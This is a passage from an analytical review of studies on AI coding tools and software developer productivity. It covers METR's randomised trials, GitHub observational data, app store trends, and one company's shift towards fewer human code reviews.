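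The evidence for ten explanations was mixed or missing. AI may have led developers to do more within each task, since they wrote 47 per cent more code relative to the task's forecast length. But that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16), and the developers who reported doing more were slowed down less. Lack of practice is harder to judge. Only 44 per cent had used Cursor before, but the slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to get a speedup of about 25 per cent. After publication, another developer admitted to having misreported their experience, which was more than 100 hours. Adding that person's tasks brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

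The remaining six explanations, which include most of the ways the method itself could have produced a slowdown, look unlikely. Measured by the length of the screen recordings, the slowdown is 25 per cent, compared with 24 per cent from developers' own reports on the same tasks. Among developers who did not accidentally leave any assigned task unfinished, it is 21 per cent. METR's staff found AI use in only three of 54 recorded tasks that developers had agreed to do without it. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial is too small for firm conclusions about subsets, so the evidence for any single cause is much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown.

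METR measured the slowdown in 16 developers, whom it did not pick at random. About three-quarters of them were slower with AI. The confidence interval comes close to zero, and treating the developers as a random sample widens it somewhat. The tasks were shorter than the developers' usual work and left out design discussions and reviewing other people's code. Becker and colleagues say that they have no evidence against a speed-up for most developers, and that their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, just as Anthropic was introducing Claude Code.

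One participant told METR afterwards that he was unlikely to take part in another such study, because he did not want to do half his work without AI.

### The second experiment

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with the latest tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results on 24 February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with their reasons for doubting them. METR (2026) had data from 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some smaller and newer. Developers again submitted their own tasks for randomisation, but METR now paid them $50 an hour.

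| Developers | Tools from | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The minus signs mean that tasks took less time. METR calls the result for returning developers "a speedup of -18%", which a reader could take for a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the literature, describes the estimate for these developers as "essentially unchanged", apparently because it misread the figure in this way. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the published figures and confirmed that tasks took less time with AI, by about 6 per cent across the whole sample.

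Other readers read the sign correctly but overstated the result. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that treat the follow-up as proof of an 18 per cent productivity boost. Both new intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a modest slowdown as well as a large gain. The change since the first trial is also uncertain, because six of the original 16 developers are missing from the follow-up and the old and new intervals overlap between +2 and +9 per cent.

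METR nevertheless thinks it likely that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this mainly on conversations with participants, and calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Conversations are not strong evidence either, because developers in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed. But the estimate for the returning group moved in the same direction, and better models could reduce several of the factors METR found behind the original slowdown, such as unreliable output.

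### How developers' choices bias the estimate

A task passes through several choices before it affects the result, and in the second experiment most of them probably made AI look less useful than it was:

1. A developer decides whether to take part. More of them than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI. If they are right about how much it helps them, the trial is missing the people who gain most. METR thinks the pay cut probably made this worse.
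2. A participant decides which tasks to submit. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers told METR they had held some back because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.
3. After the coin flip, she decides whether to finish the task. Some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them. If they skip the slowest ones, the remaining tasks make working by hand look faster than it is.

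If developers hold back a task before random assignment, the comparison stays fair but covers a less typical set of tasks. Abandoning a task after assignment is more serious, because the two groups of tasks are then no longer alike. Becker and colleagues control for each task's forecast time, which can correct part of that imbalance, but not the part caused by tasks that turned out harder than anyone expected.

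An invented example shows how much withholding tasks can matter. Suppose the developer at the web shop has ten tasks. Six are fixes to checkout code she knows thoroughly, and each takes two hours with or without AI. The other four are tedious jobs, such as moving old pages to a new layout, and each takes three hours by hand or one hour with AI. She dreads being told to do the tedious jobs by hand, so she submits only one of them.

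| Tasks counted | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 24 | 16 | −33% |
| The seven she submits | 15 | 13 | −13% |
| The six fixes alone | 12 | 12 | 0% |

The trial would measure a saving of about 13 per cent. Recruiting a thousand developers like her would make that figure more precise but no closer to the 33 per cent she saves across all ten tasks. Suppose a colleague has the same ten tasks, AI cuts his total from 24 hours to 12, and he refuses to take part in the trial. AI then reduces their combined time from 48 hours to 28, a saving of 42 per cent, but the trial would still measure 13 per cent because it excludes his work.

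The figure for all ten tasks can also be misleading, because an estimate based on the tasks people choose once they have AI can overstate the gain. Perhaps she moved two of those pages only because AI made it quick, and would never have moved them by hand. In that case AI saved her no time on those two, although they may still have been worth doing. For the eight tasks she would have done anyway, the time falls from 18 hours to 14, or 22 per cent. METR's note on task substitution (2026) deals with the same problem, and suggests that an estimate based on people's old tasks will tend to understate the gain.

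Running several agents at once causes a different kind of error. Suppose a developer takes five minutes to brief an agent, spends forty minutes on another job and then checks the agent's work for fifteen. She could report an hour, which hides most of the saving, or twenty minutes, which overstates the saving by whatever time she lost switching between jobs. When she works by hand, the two figures are nearly the same, so the error almost entirely affects the times reported for work with AI. Participants told METR that such work was hard to time, and METR's progress report for February 2026 says many developers now work this way.

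METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain. The missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias, but they include the heaviest users of AI. The first trial offers some support for METR's view, because developers there could tell where AI would help most, even though they overestimated the savings. The tasks developers now hold back are therefore probably the ones with larger savings, though these may still be much smaller than the developers expect. Some participants also said that the quality of their work, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed when they used AI. A comparison of times cannot correct for that, whether the work was better or worse.

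TFD looked for the same pattern among the tasks that developers did submit. AI cut task time by 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5 per cent on the rest. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25 per cent. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, TFD estimated an overall saving of about 20 per cent.

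This is a rough check on how large the selection effect might be. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger contrast, and reports no intervals. The largest of 57 estimates is also usually due in part to luck. If the missing tasks are like the submitted ones for which developers had high hopes, including them would not change METR's results much. A very large gain would require tasks quite unlike those in the data, such as the one that takes two hours with AI and twenty by hand. The trial has too little data on such tasks to show how common they are.

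### What the trials show together

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies of developer productivity, ten of them randomised. The studies mostly measured task time, but some measured commits or lines of code, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between working with and without AI divided by the standard deviation. The pooled effect was 0.33, a moderate gain, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

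| Setting | Pooled effect (*g*) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.73 | Below 0.001 |
| Companies | 0.19 | 0.448 |
| Open source | 0.01 | 0.975 |

Differences in setting account for about 36 per cent of the variation between studies. Laboratory tasks tend to be short and self-contained and to need little knowledge of existing code. Becker and colleagues would also expect AI to do best on such tasks. Only three studies cover companies and four cover open-source projects, so the low figures for those settings are not good evidence that AI has no effect there.

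The variation between studies matters more than the average effect. Maier and colleagues estimate the between-study variance at 0.22, a standard deviation of about 0.47. If the true effects follow a normal distribution around 0.33, AI would reduce productivity in roughly a quarter of settings. Studies with a lower risk of bias also had smaller effects (0.08 against 0.50), although that difference could be due to chance.

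Maier and colleagues found that the pooled effect stayed stable as they added studies from 2022 to 2025, and suggest that the raw capability of the models may not be the main driver of gains. Their data can barely test this, because a running average changes slowly and they stopped searching on 5 December 2025, before METR published its second experiment. Six of the 14 studies used GitHub Copilot and only two used Cursor, so the analysis mostly describes tools that developers had before today's agents.

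Other reviews also find mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a Microsoft study, describes the results of controlled experiments as mostly positive but notes that studies where developers bring their own work have been very small. In one such study, with 19 participants, AI resolved only about half of their tasks. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity across the literature, while a typical study uses about five.

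### Measuring speed when developers will not give up AI

METR has tried some methods that do not require anyone to work without AI, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but estimated that it raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR had expected such a gap, because people use AI for extra tasks that it makes quick but that matter less. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. AI was lengthening task times in METR's trial in spring 2025, though the survey covered different people and asked about value as well as speed. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

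METR's transcript analysis (2026) instead used a language model to estimate how long the work in Claude Code sessions would have taken an experienced engineer. It covered seven METR staff and probably overstates their overall time saving because it leaves out the work they did without AI. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code, and used economic models to infer that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which a line count cannot establish, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

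Observational studies, such as Demirer and colleagues' comparison of commits and releases, also avoid the problem of refusal, but they need another way to separate the effect of the tool from the choices of the people who use it.

Bowley doubts that a practical controlled experiment is still possible when nearly everyone uses AI. METR is considering several designs, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay could persuade more developers to work without AI, but the cost rises as that work becomes slower relative to using AI. Setting everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would bring back the artificial exercises that METR had wanted to avoid. Assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI would remove some of the selection between tasks, but fewer people would agree to take part because they might have to give up AI for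 the whole trial.

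## Observational studies: from written code to released software

Developers leave records of what they produce whether or not they take part in a trial. An observational study compares those records from before and after a developer starts using a tool.

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public histories up to March 2026. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied confidential records of when Copilot users started using each of its tools. The researchers tracked output from lines of code through to releases, which matters because committed code may never reach users.

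### Matching each adopter to a developer from the year before

Developers often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy. Comparing them with an average developer would credit the tool with the busy spell. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked for people who were active at the same point in the calendar, one year earlier:

1. They dated each adoption. For Claude Code, the date is the developer's first commit to a CLAUDE.md file. For the asynchronous agents it is the first pull request by the agent, and for Copilot's other tools it comes from Microsoft's records.
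2. They listed developers who had opened a pull request on the same date a year before and had never visibly adopted any of the tools. Where the date came from Microsoft's records, they matched by week, and both developers needed a commit and a pull request in that week.
3. From this list they chose the developer whose total commits over the preceding eleven weeks came closest to the adopter's. Each control could serve only once.

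The comparison uses developers from 2024 because those without visible traces of AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. Those who did not use it in 2025 may have been less active developers, which would exaggerate the tools' effect. Using the same date in the previous year also lines up holidays and university terms. However, anything else that raised activity on GitHub between the two years would inflate the estimate. Controls from 2024 could have been using autocomplete or a chatbot, which would bias the estimate downward.

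The researchers then divided each person's weekly output by their own average over the eleven weeks. Suppose the developer at the web shop goes from 1 to 2.3, while her match goes from 1 to 1.2. The estimated effect is the difference between 2.3 and 1.2, which is 1.1, or 110 per cent. Demirer and colleagues prefer the estimates for weeks 21 to 30, because people experiment at first. In the week of adoption, commits outside agents' pull requests were 259 per cent above the baseline.

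This method gives every developer equal weight, however much they produce. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 40 to 44, the average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined output rises by only 12 per cent. The figures therefore measure the average adopter's gain, and total output may have grown much less.

### Gains at each stage

| Stage | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three, as a multiple of the baseline |
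|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No separate estimate | 1.3 |

The last column adds the three effects to a baseline of 1. For commits, that is 1 + 0.36 + 1.09 + 0.34, or about 2.8. The researchers did not follow anyone through all three stages of adoption. The autocomplete estimates come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the others from people who took up agents in 2025, many of whom probably had autocomplete already. The total is right only if the gains from each kind of tool add to those from the previous one.

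The 17.3 figure for lines of code needs the most caution because agents write verbose code. Demirer and colleagues point out that verbosity cannot directly inflate the number of commits, pull requests or releases. Developers might make more commits by splitting work into smaller pieces, but the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

The asynchronous column has no control group, because an agent's pull requests are zero by definition before adoption. The researchers count what the agent produced and divide it by the developer's earlier output. If a developer gives the agent work she would have done herself, her own commits fall, and that loss appears in the synchronous column. Asynchronous agents are also an exception to the pattern of shrinking gains. They have a larger effect on pull requests than on commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves.

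Asynchronous agents have no separate figure for releases, because they cannot publish a release and the researchers could not distinguish the agent's share of one from the human's. But the 20 per cent in the synchronous column includes releases by developers who had adopted asynchronous agents.

The gain in releases also varies a lot by tool. It was 29 per cent for Claude Code's adopters but close to zero for Copilot's synchronous agent and for Codex. The estimates for those two are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss. Claude Code also had the largest effect on commits, 199 per cent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether Claude Code is better or whether it attracted developers who would benefit more from any agent.

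### What could still inflate the estimates

Before adoption, the output of adopters and their matches moved in parallel at every stage, which rules out a gradual build-up that was already under way. A new job or project that began in the same week as the tool could still explain a later difference in output, and a developer who writes a CLAUDE.md file may well be setting up a new project.

To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. The researchers dated Docker adoption by a developer's first commit to a Dockerfile, much as they did for Claude Code. Activity jumped after developers adopted either product, then fell back within about five weeks. GitHub Pro had no clear lasting effect on commits, but Docker's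 effect settled at a 23 per cent increase.

| Stage | Synchronous agents | Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +741% | +183% |
| Commits | +109% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +65% | +22% |
| Repositories worked on | +26% | +4% |
| Releases | +20% | +12% |

If busy periods account for Docker's entire effect, and inflate the estimates for agents equally, agents still raise commits by 86 per cent. The gain in releases falls to 8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from roughly −3 to +18 if the two estimates are independent. This is a strict test, because Docker makes software easier to ship and may itself have increased releases, but the gain in releases is still much less certain than the gain in commits.

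The timing of the gains is better evidence that agents had a real effect. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect on commits levelled off over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November. There was no such rise among early adopters of autocomplete, which kept the same model throughout the period. If developers had simply been busier when they adopted Claude Code, that would not explain a second increase months later.

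The averages also depend heavily on people who had produced very little before adopting agents. Demirer and colleagues sorted adopters into ten equal groups by earlier output, separately for each measure. Agents raised commits by 1,285 per cent in the least active group and 12 per cent in the most active. For releases, the gains ranged from 59 per cent to about zero. When both extreme groups are left out and the rest are weighted by size, the average gain is 102 per cent for commits, close to the main estimate, but 400 per cent for lines of code, well below the 741 per cent in the table.

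Demirer and colleagues say that gains shrink from code to releases at all levels of developer activity, but their figures for the busiest developers fit this poorly. In the two most active groups, lines of code rose less than commits did, and in the most active group lines of code fell by 3 per cent. The researchers cap extreme values, which probably compresses the estimates for these groups the most, so the exact numbers may not mean much. Still, the steep drop in gains from lines to commits seems to come mainly from less active developers.

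The stages also cover different people. For releases, the researchers leave out developers who had none in the eleven weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. This removes about 88 per cent of the agent adoptions in the data. The estimated gain in releases therefore excludes people who publish their first software with an agent's help, although they might be among the people agents help most.

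### The weak-link explanation

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the weak-link hypothesis from economics. When a product needs several inputs that cannot easily replace one another, the scarcest one limits output. At the web shop, an agent might produce three times as much code, but someone still has to decide what customers need, check that the pages work together and prepare the release.

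Their model treats software as a chain of stages. Each stage combines the output of the one before, *x*, with the effort that people put in at that stage, *e*:

*y* = [*αx*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*e*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*α* sets the relative importance of the two inputs. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. When *σ* is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher *σ* is, the better extra code can make up for missing human effort. When *σ* is below 1, the inputs are complements, and plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other.

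Now suppose AI multiplies the earlier output by *A* while human effort stays the same. The output of the stage changes by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

where *θ* is the percentage by which output grows when the earlier stage supplies 1 per cent more. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. As an illustration, give code and human effort equal weight, so that *θ* is 0.5. Tripling the code then gives

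(0.5 × 3^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

| Change at the web shop (illustrative) | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| Twice the code, same human effort | 21% |
| Three times the code, same human effort | 24% |
| Unlimited code, same human effort | 26% |
| Twice the code and twice the human effort | 100% |

Doubling the code yields most of the possible gain in output. If the elasticity, *σ*, were 1, tripling the code would raise output by 73 per cent and there would be no ceiling. The argument therefore depends mainly on the elasticity being low.

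To estimate it, the researchers used only the autocomplete results, because that tool affects nothing but the writing of code. They looked for the values of *θ* and *σ* that best reproduced the decline from lines to releases, assuming the same values at every stage, and arrived at about 0.75 and 0.25. Putting those values into the formula, and starting from the observed 228 per cent rise in lines, gives the following:

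| Stage | Rise in the model | Rise in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Repositories worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

With the same values, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10 per cent after all five stages. Releases rose by about 20 per cent among adopters of agents, so if the model is right, agents must help with more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the middle stages, where the model accounts for only about a third of the gains from synchronous agents. They suggest that agents also help people prepare commits and pull requests, for example by summarising changes.

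The fit is good, but a model with two adjustable parameters can fit five declining points fairly easily. The model also holds human effort fixed, although a developer who types less can spend the saved time checking code. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and regard the estimates as suggestive. Docker's effects also shrink, from 183 per cent for lines of code to 12 per cent for releases, even though Docker does not write code. So some of the decline probably appears whenever developers become more active, whether or not AI work is waiting on people.

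If the weak-link account is broadly right, help near the end of the development process increases output more than the same help at the start, because fewer later stages dilute it. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, a plain-language MIT article by Eastwood, Demirer recommends smaller teams and more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. These are reasonable inferences, but the study did not test either change. It also did not measure how long changes waited for a reviewer, so it cannot show whether review in particular is the bottleneck.

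### Whether releases measure value

A release is closer to what users receive than a commit is, but it is a crude unit because it can contain anything from one corrected spelling mistake to a year's work. If the web shop publishes a release every month, and an agent helps it put both the password-reset page and the gift-voucher page into the June release instead of just one, customers get twice as much, but the study records no gain because it still counts one release. Many websites also publish changes continuously without creating a formal release on GitHub.

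Demirer and colleagues' method of counting releases can also overstate the gain. For each week, they count how many of the repositories that a developer has committed to in the past twelve weeks had a release. A developer who starts contributing to a second project therefore gets credit for that project's releases, even if it ships no more often than before. Developers who adopted agents worked in about 26 per cent more repositories each week, which might by itself explain much of the 20 per cent rise in releases.

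So the true effect on delivered software could be smaller or larger than 30 per cent. The study measures quality only indirectly, through app ratings and downloads, which don't show whether a release works well or is pleasant to use. It also leaves out private repositories, and with them most software that companies sell or build for their own staff. In Microsoft's records for November 2025, only 24 per cent of the people using Copilot's asynchronous agent appeared as adopters in public data, though about 73 per cent of those adopters' use of the agent was public. The results may therefore describe these adopters fairly well but miss developers who work only in private repositories.

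### More apps, but no more use

App store data let researchers check whether people use the additional software. Demirer and colleagues tracked new products on four app stores, excluding products from large platform owners such as Apple and Google.

| Store | New products per month |
|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025; about 100,000 in April 2026 |
| Google Play | Down to about 42,000 by January 2025; about 60,000 by mid-2026 |
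| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 in 2023; about 13,000 by mid-2026 |
| SourceForge (mostly desktop software) | Little change |

The rise in software releases coincides with the spread of agents, but there is no control group to show whether agents caused it. Growth in browser extensions began in 2024, before agents were common, and developers may have built some new apps because customers wanted products with AI in them.

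The researchers added up how much each month's new products in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores were used in their first three months. They counted installations for Google and Chrome, and ratings for Apple, which does not publish downloads. Between 2024 and 2025, total use was roughly stable for Apple and Google, even though there were many more new apps. It fell for Chrome, continuing an earlier decline.

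The share of new apps and browser extensions that attracted almost nobody also rose. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. In Chrome's, the share of new extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people are finding apps that suit them better, even if they spend no more time on apps.

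The total number of new apps also grew, which weakens that inference. If 21 per cent of 50,000 new apps reach ten ratings, that is 10,500 apps, while 14 per cent of 100,000 is 14,000. This is only a rough check, because the shares and the monthly totals do not refer to exactly the same dates. But the number of new apps with at least a small audience may have grown even as their share fell.

The flat totals have several possible causes. The additional apps may be poor, or their makers may not have tested and improved them enough. Good apps may also go unnoticed because search results and people's free time are limited. Demirer and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. New apps can also take more than three months to find an audience. The totals exclude improvements to existing products, such as a bank using agents to improve its old app. They are therefore good evidence against a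 sudden boom in the use of new apps, but much weaker evidence about software as a whole.

### Companies that already used Cursor

Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of Cursor users. Schulz (2025) summarises the results in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, on Cursor's own website. Sarkar compared organisations that were already using Cursor when it introduced its agent with others that did not use Cursor during the period. After the agent became the default, the organisations using Cursor merged 39 per cent more pull requests, relative to the trend in the others. Demirer and colleagues cite the study among those that found gains of 35 to 40 per cent.

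Sarkar's design has an advantage over theirs because Cursor decided when to change the default, and that date is unlikely to coincide with the start of a developer's busy spell. The average pull request also stayed about the same size, in lines and in files, which is evidence that teams were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Teams did not reverse merged changes noticeably more often.

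The two groups of organisations may have differed in other ways, though. Those that adopted an AI editor early might have been growing faster or hiring more programmers. But those in the comparison group could have been using rival AI tools, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result.

Merging a pull request is only one step towards a release, and some of the extra ones may never lead to anything users notice. LeadDev, a trade publication, gives examples of requests to the agent, including reorganising large files, writing documentation and drafting test plans. Such work can make a project easier to maintain without changing what it does for customers, so counting releases or downloads would not measure its value.

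Sarkar and Cursor later followed 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, in a study Melas-Kyriazi describes in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*. Demirer and colleagues report that weekly messages to agents rose by 44 per cent after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 appeared, mostly for more complex tasks. This shows that people used agents more, but the amount of finished work may not have risen as much.

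### Projects with and without earlier AI tools

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, studied whole open-source projects that had at least ten pull requests by agents. They dated each project's adoption to the first of these pull requests, and separated projects that showed no sign of an AI code editor from those that had used one before adopting an agent.

| | No sign of an AI editor | AI editor already in use |
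|---|---|---|
| Projects with agents | 401 | 117 |
| Matched projects without agents | 606 | 73 |
| Average change in commits | +36% | +3% |
| Average change in lines added | +77% | −6% |

In the projects without an AI editor, commits rose by about 111 per cent in the month of adoption. The gain then shrank, though lines added were still well above their expected level six months later. In the projects that already had an AI editor, commits rose briefly by 16 to 28 per cent, but by the sixth month they were about 35 per cent below the expected level.

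This matters for the totals that Demirer and colleagues calculate by adding up the effects of successive tools. If a team has already gained most of what AI can offer it, an agent will add less than those totals imply. But the projects with an AI editor were also far more popular, with a median of 423 stars against 68 for those without, and had many more pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the effort of coordinating work on a mature project may be what limits the gain. The estimate for these projects is also imprecise, with a confidence interval for commits from about −14 to +23 per cent.

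The comparison projects are a weakness in both groups. To find them, the researchers built a statistical model of which projects were likely to adopt an agent. It could tell adopters from non-adopters with an accuracy score between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the two are that easy to tell apart, few non-adopters really resemble the adopters. Requiring ten agent pull requests also removes projects that tried an agent and soon gave it up, which probably makes the average gain look larger. (The same study measured code quality, with less favourable results.)

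### Why these results differ from METR's first trial

Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced developers 19 per cent slower, whereas the observational studies mostly find gains, some very large. These results can all be correct, because the researchers studied different people doing different tasks and measured different outcomes.

METR's developers were experts on their own large projects, while those on GitHub ranged from full-time professionals to people who made a commit every few weeks. In Demirer and colleagues' data, synchronous agents increased commits by 217 per cent for the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent for the most active quarter. As expected, the most active developers gained less, but METR found a slowdown, so activity alone cannot explain the disagreement.

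The tools had also improved since METR's trial in early 2025. Demirer and colleagues measured the effects of agents five to seven months after adoption, so their figures come from the second half of 2025 and early 2026. They found that Claude Code's effect grew after a better model arrived, which supports this explanation, as does the direction of the results in METR's second experiment.

People in the observational studies had also chosen to use agents, or worked for companies that had, and presumably expected to benefit. METR chose at random which tasks developers could use AI for, regardless of whether the tasks suited it.

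But the biggest difference is probably that METR measured how many hours a given task took, while Demirer and colleagues counted what a developer produced in a week and had no record of how long she worked. Suppose someone maintains a small program in her spare time and makes one change a week, which takes five hours. With an agent, each change takes six hours, but the work is less tiring and she enjoys it enough to spend twelve hours a week on it, so she makes two changes. A trial like METR's would show her taking 20 per cent longer on each change, and a study of her commits would show her output doubling.

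The ease that one of METR's participants described makes this plausible. Running several agents at once or taking on extra jobs can also raise weekly output without making any single task quicker. The 180 per cent rise in commits is therefore an estimate of how much more adopters produced, but it is weak evidence of how much they produced per hour.

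## Company records and surveys of code review

If developers open twice as many pull requests, their colleagues have twice as many to review, unless the team skips some or leaves them to an AI reviewer. Public repositories only partly show which of these happens, because most professional code is private. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a company's own records of who or what reviewed each change.

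### A company that set out to double its output

The company, which the researchers do not name, sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a target of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for Cursor and Claude Code without usage limits. The researchers consider this close to the best case for a rollout and treat the gains as an upper bound for the industry.

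The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Most results come from the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the tools' logs, 451 of them used Cursor or Claude Code at some point and 113 never did.

To estimate the effect on output, the researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after she first used AI. They then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They did not compare users with non-users directly because early adopters were already opening far more pull requests.

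To measure the effect on review, the researchers compared pull requests that the company had labelled "created-by-ai" with unlabelled ones by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The label was rare before the target and covered about 90 per cent of pull requests by April 2026. The researchers could not observe how the company applies the label, and it does not record how much of a change AI wrote. It is also inconsistent with the logs, since 36 of the 113 developers who never used AI according to the logs had opened at least one labelled pull request. Including these developers in the comparison group probably makes the gain in output look smaller than it was.

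### How much output rose

Between January and April 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 she opened 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues estimate how much of this came with AI use by fitting

log *y* = *d* + *m* + *β*·AI + *γ*·log(1 + *L*)

where *y* is the number of pull requests a developer opens in a month, *d* is a constant for that developer and *m* a constant for that calendar month. AI is 1 if she used it that month and 0 if not, and *L* is the number of lines AI had written for her by the end of the month before. Output rises by about 12 per cent when she starts using AI (*β* = 0.11) and keeps rising as she uses it more. At the level of use in April 2026, the two effects add up to 0.38, and *e*^0.38 is 1.46.

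The gap between 1.46 and 2.09 reflects company-wide growth, which the monthly constants absorb. The 1.46 is uncertain. Developers who ship more also accumulate more AI-written lines, so *γ* partly measures the effect of output on AI use. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI put the average gain at about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither figure is clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

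A target like this one also tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent. Developers were active on about one more day a month. The researchers take this as evidence that developers were not gaming the target, but note that longer changes may simply contain wordier code. Reviewers had to deal with the extra changes whether AI or something else caused the increase.

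### More reviews, but a smaller share of changes reviewed

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

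The table shows the number of changes in each category, calculated from these shares and the 2.09-fold rise in output. A developer's monthly output in early 2025 is set at 1.

| Pull requests per developer | Early share | Late share | Early number | Late number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 2.09 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
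| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 0.89 | 1.42 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The time windows may not match exactly, because the output baseline is January to April 2025 and He and colleagues do not say which month the 89 per cent figure comes from. A mismatch would not reverse either change. Even if people had reviewed every pull request in early 2025, the number they reviewed would have risen by 42 per cent. The number without human review would also have risen, unless at least two-thirds of pull requests already lacked it.

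The number of changes people review can therefore rise while the share they review falls. People at this company reviewed about 60 per cent more pull requests per developer than before, but about six times as many went through without a colleague's review. Across the whole company, there were 3.1 times as many changes in April 2026 as in a typical month of early 2025, and 32 per cent of them had no review from a colleague. Those unreviewed changes amounted to 0.99 times the total for a typical month of early 2025.

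Changes that skip human review affect the risk of a dangerous mistake more than extra reviews do, because one bad change is enough to leak customers' addresses. The size of the effect depends on which changes skipped review. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. If it chose trivial ones, the added risk may be small.

Skipping human review also explains how the company kept up. At the worst point, one pull request in ten took 66 hours or more from first commit to merge, and this figure later fell. Among pull requests that received a human review with comments, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. A smaller share of changes went through this slower review, so Demirer and colleagues' *φ*, the amount of code that a unit of review effort can clear,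 would have risen here even if the code had not improved.

### Merge times, reverts and fixes

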